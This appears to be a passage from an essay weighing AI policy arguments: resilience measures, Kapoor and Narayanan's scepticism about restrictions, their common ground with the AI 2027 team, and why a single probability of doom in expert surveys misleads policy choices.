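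The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* favors measures that build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. It proposes better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, rewards for people who report security flaws, and help for hospitals, schools and power grids that can't defend themselves against cyberattacks. These measures would be useful even if the attackers used no AI. The paper contrasts them with "extraordinary" interventions, which act on harms that haven't yet occurred, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypass normal lawmaking. It accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted but argues that it needs a stronger justification, especially when less restrictive alternatives exist.

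The examples in that essay concern people who misuse AI. Resilience is harder to rely on against superintelligence because humanity would not recover from an existential catastrophe. Defending power grids and laboratories is still worthwhile because it might make it harder for an AI system to gain control. Whether these defenses would be enough depends on how capable the system is, which the two sides disagree about.

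By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were paying more attention to the questions that worry their opponents. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI a transformative technology, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They also argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society, and that resilience should become central among a broad set of defences.

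The new organisation will regularly test whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research, partly to get early warning of AI's effects. In its first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. A government could show this sort of evidence to the public. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed seems to conflict with this result, though Anthropic has withheld much of the information behind the finding. Both can be right if AI speeds up tasks with checkable answers but still fails at open-ended ones. Unlike another survey about extinction, further tests could show whether that gap is closing.

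People with opposite forecasts can also agree on policy. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expected gradual growth, wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, who expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade. They agreed that AI should not be allowed to control critical systems on its own or improve itself unmonitored, that developers should be transparent and accept independent audits, and that governments should build the capacity to track AI. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a report on European policy, applies the same idea more systematically. It describes five futures, including an arms race and international cooperation, and proposes twenty policies expected to perform well in all of them.

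### Uncertainty and confident inaction

Narayanan and Kapoor's boldest claim by far is that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", meaning existential risk. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. If nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also help if it is high.

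The reader is right about the inconsistency. The later essay on extraordinary intervention argues that restrictions would backfire, for example by leaving society unprepared when a dangerous model spreads anyway. But this is a forecast about AI, governments and companies over many years. It has no better reference class than the forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, and their case against surveys does not support it.

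Uncertainty about catastrophic risk doesn't show that governments should restrict AI. A bad restriction could concentrate power in a few companies or delay useful medicines, and those harms are uncertain too. Someone who says we can't rule out catastrophe still has to explain why a particular law would make it less likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor can appeal to the burden of proof, which they place on whoever wants to limit freedom. This is a political principle about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, and it is reasonable to give it weight. It works best when waiting does little harm, because the government can act once the evidence arrives. They concede at the start of their essay that with existential risks it may be too late by then. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* team, rejects both setting "speculative" risks aside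 and putting off preparation until risks are immediate. The team expects AI to begin improving itself rapidly within two to ten years of the reply. If that is right, there is little time to gather evidence, and a government might have to decide based on arguments and early measurements.

Another comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a problem that would remain even if researchers were excellent forecasters. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, but a single probability of doom already includes a guess about what people will do. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, the overall estimate of the danger could be low because we would probably try to deflect it, but that wouldn't mean the deflection was unnecessary.

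The 5 percent in the AI Impacts survey has the same defect. Consider a researcher who thinks that the risk is 2 percent with strict safety rules and 12 percent without them, and who sees a 70 percent chance that governments will adopt the rules. The researcher's overall estimate is

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5 percent.

A colleague who thinks the rules would make no difference might put the risk at 5 percent with or without them. Both give the same survey answer, but only the one who expects the rules to reduce the risk has a strong reason to support them.

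A survey could describe one specific rule, such as compulsory outside testing before release, and ask each researcher for the probability of catastrophe with and without it. The answers would still be guesses, but they would be about the choice that a government has to make. This comparison doesn't need a future without safety work as its baseline, so the commenter goes too far in concluding that probabilities are entirely useless here. The commenter's reason is that no one can define such a future, because companies try to make AI controllable as part of building a good product.
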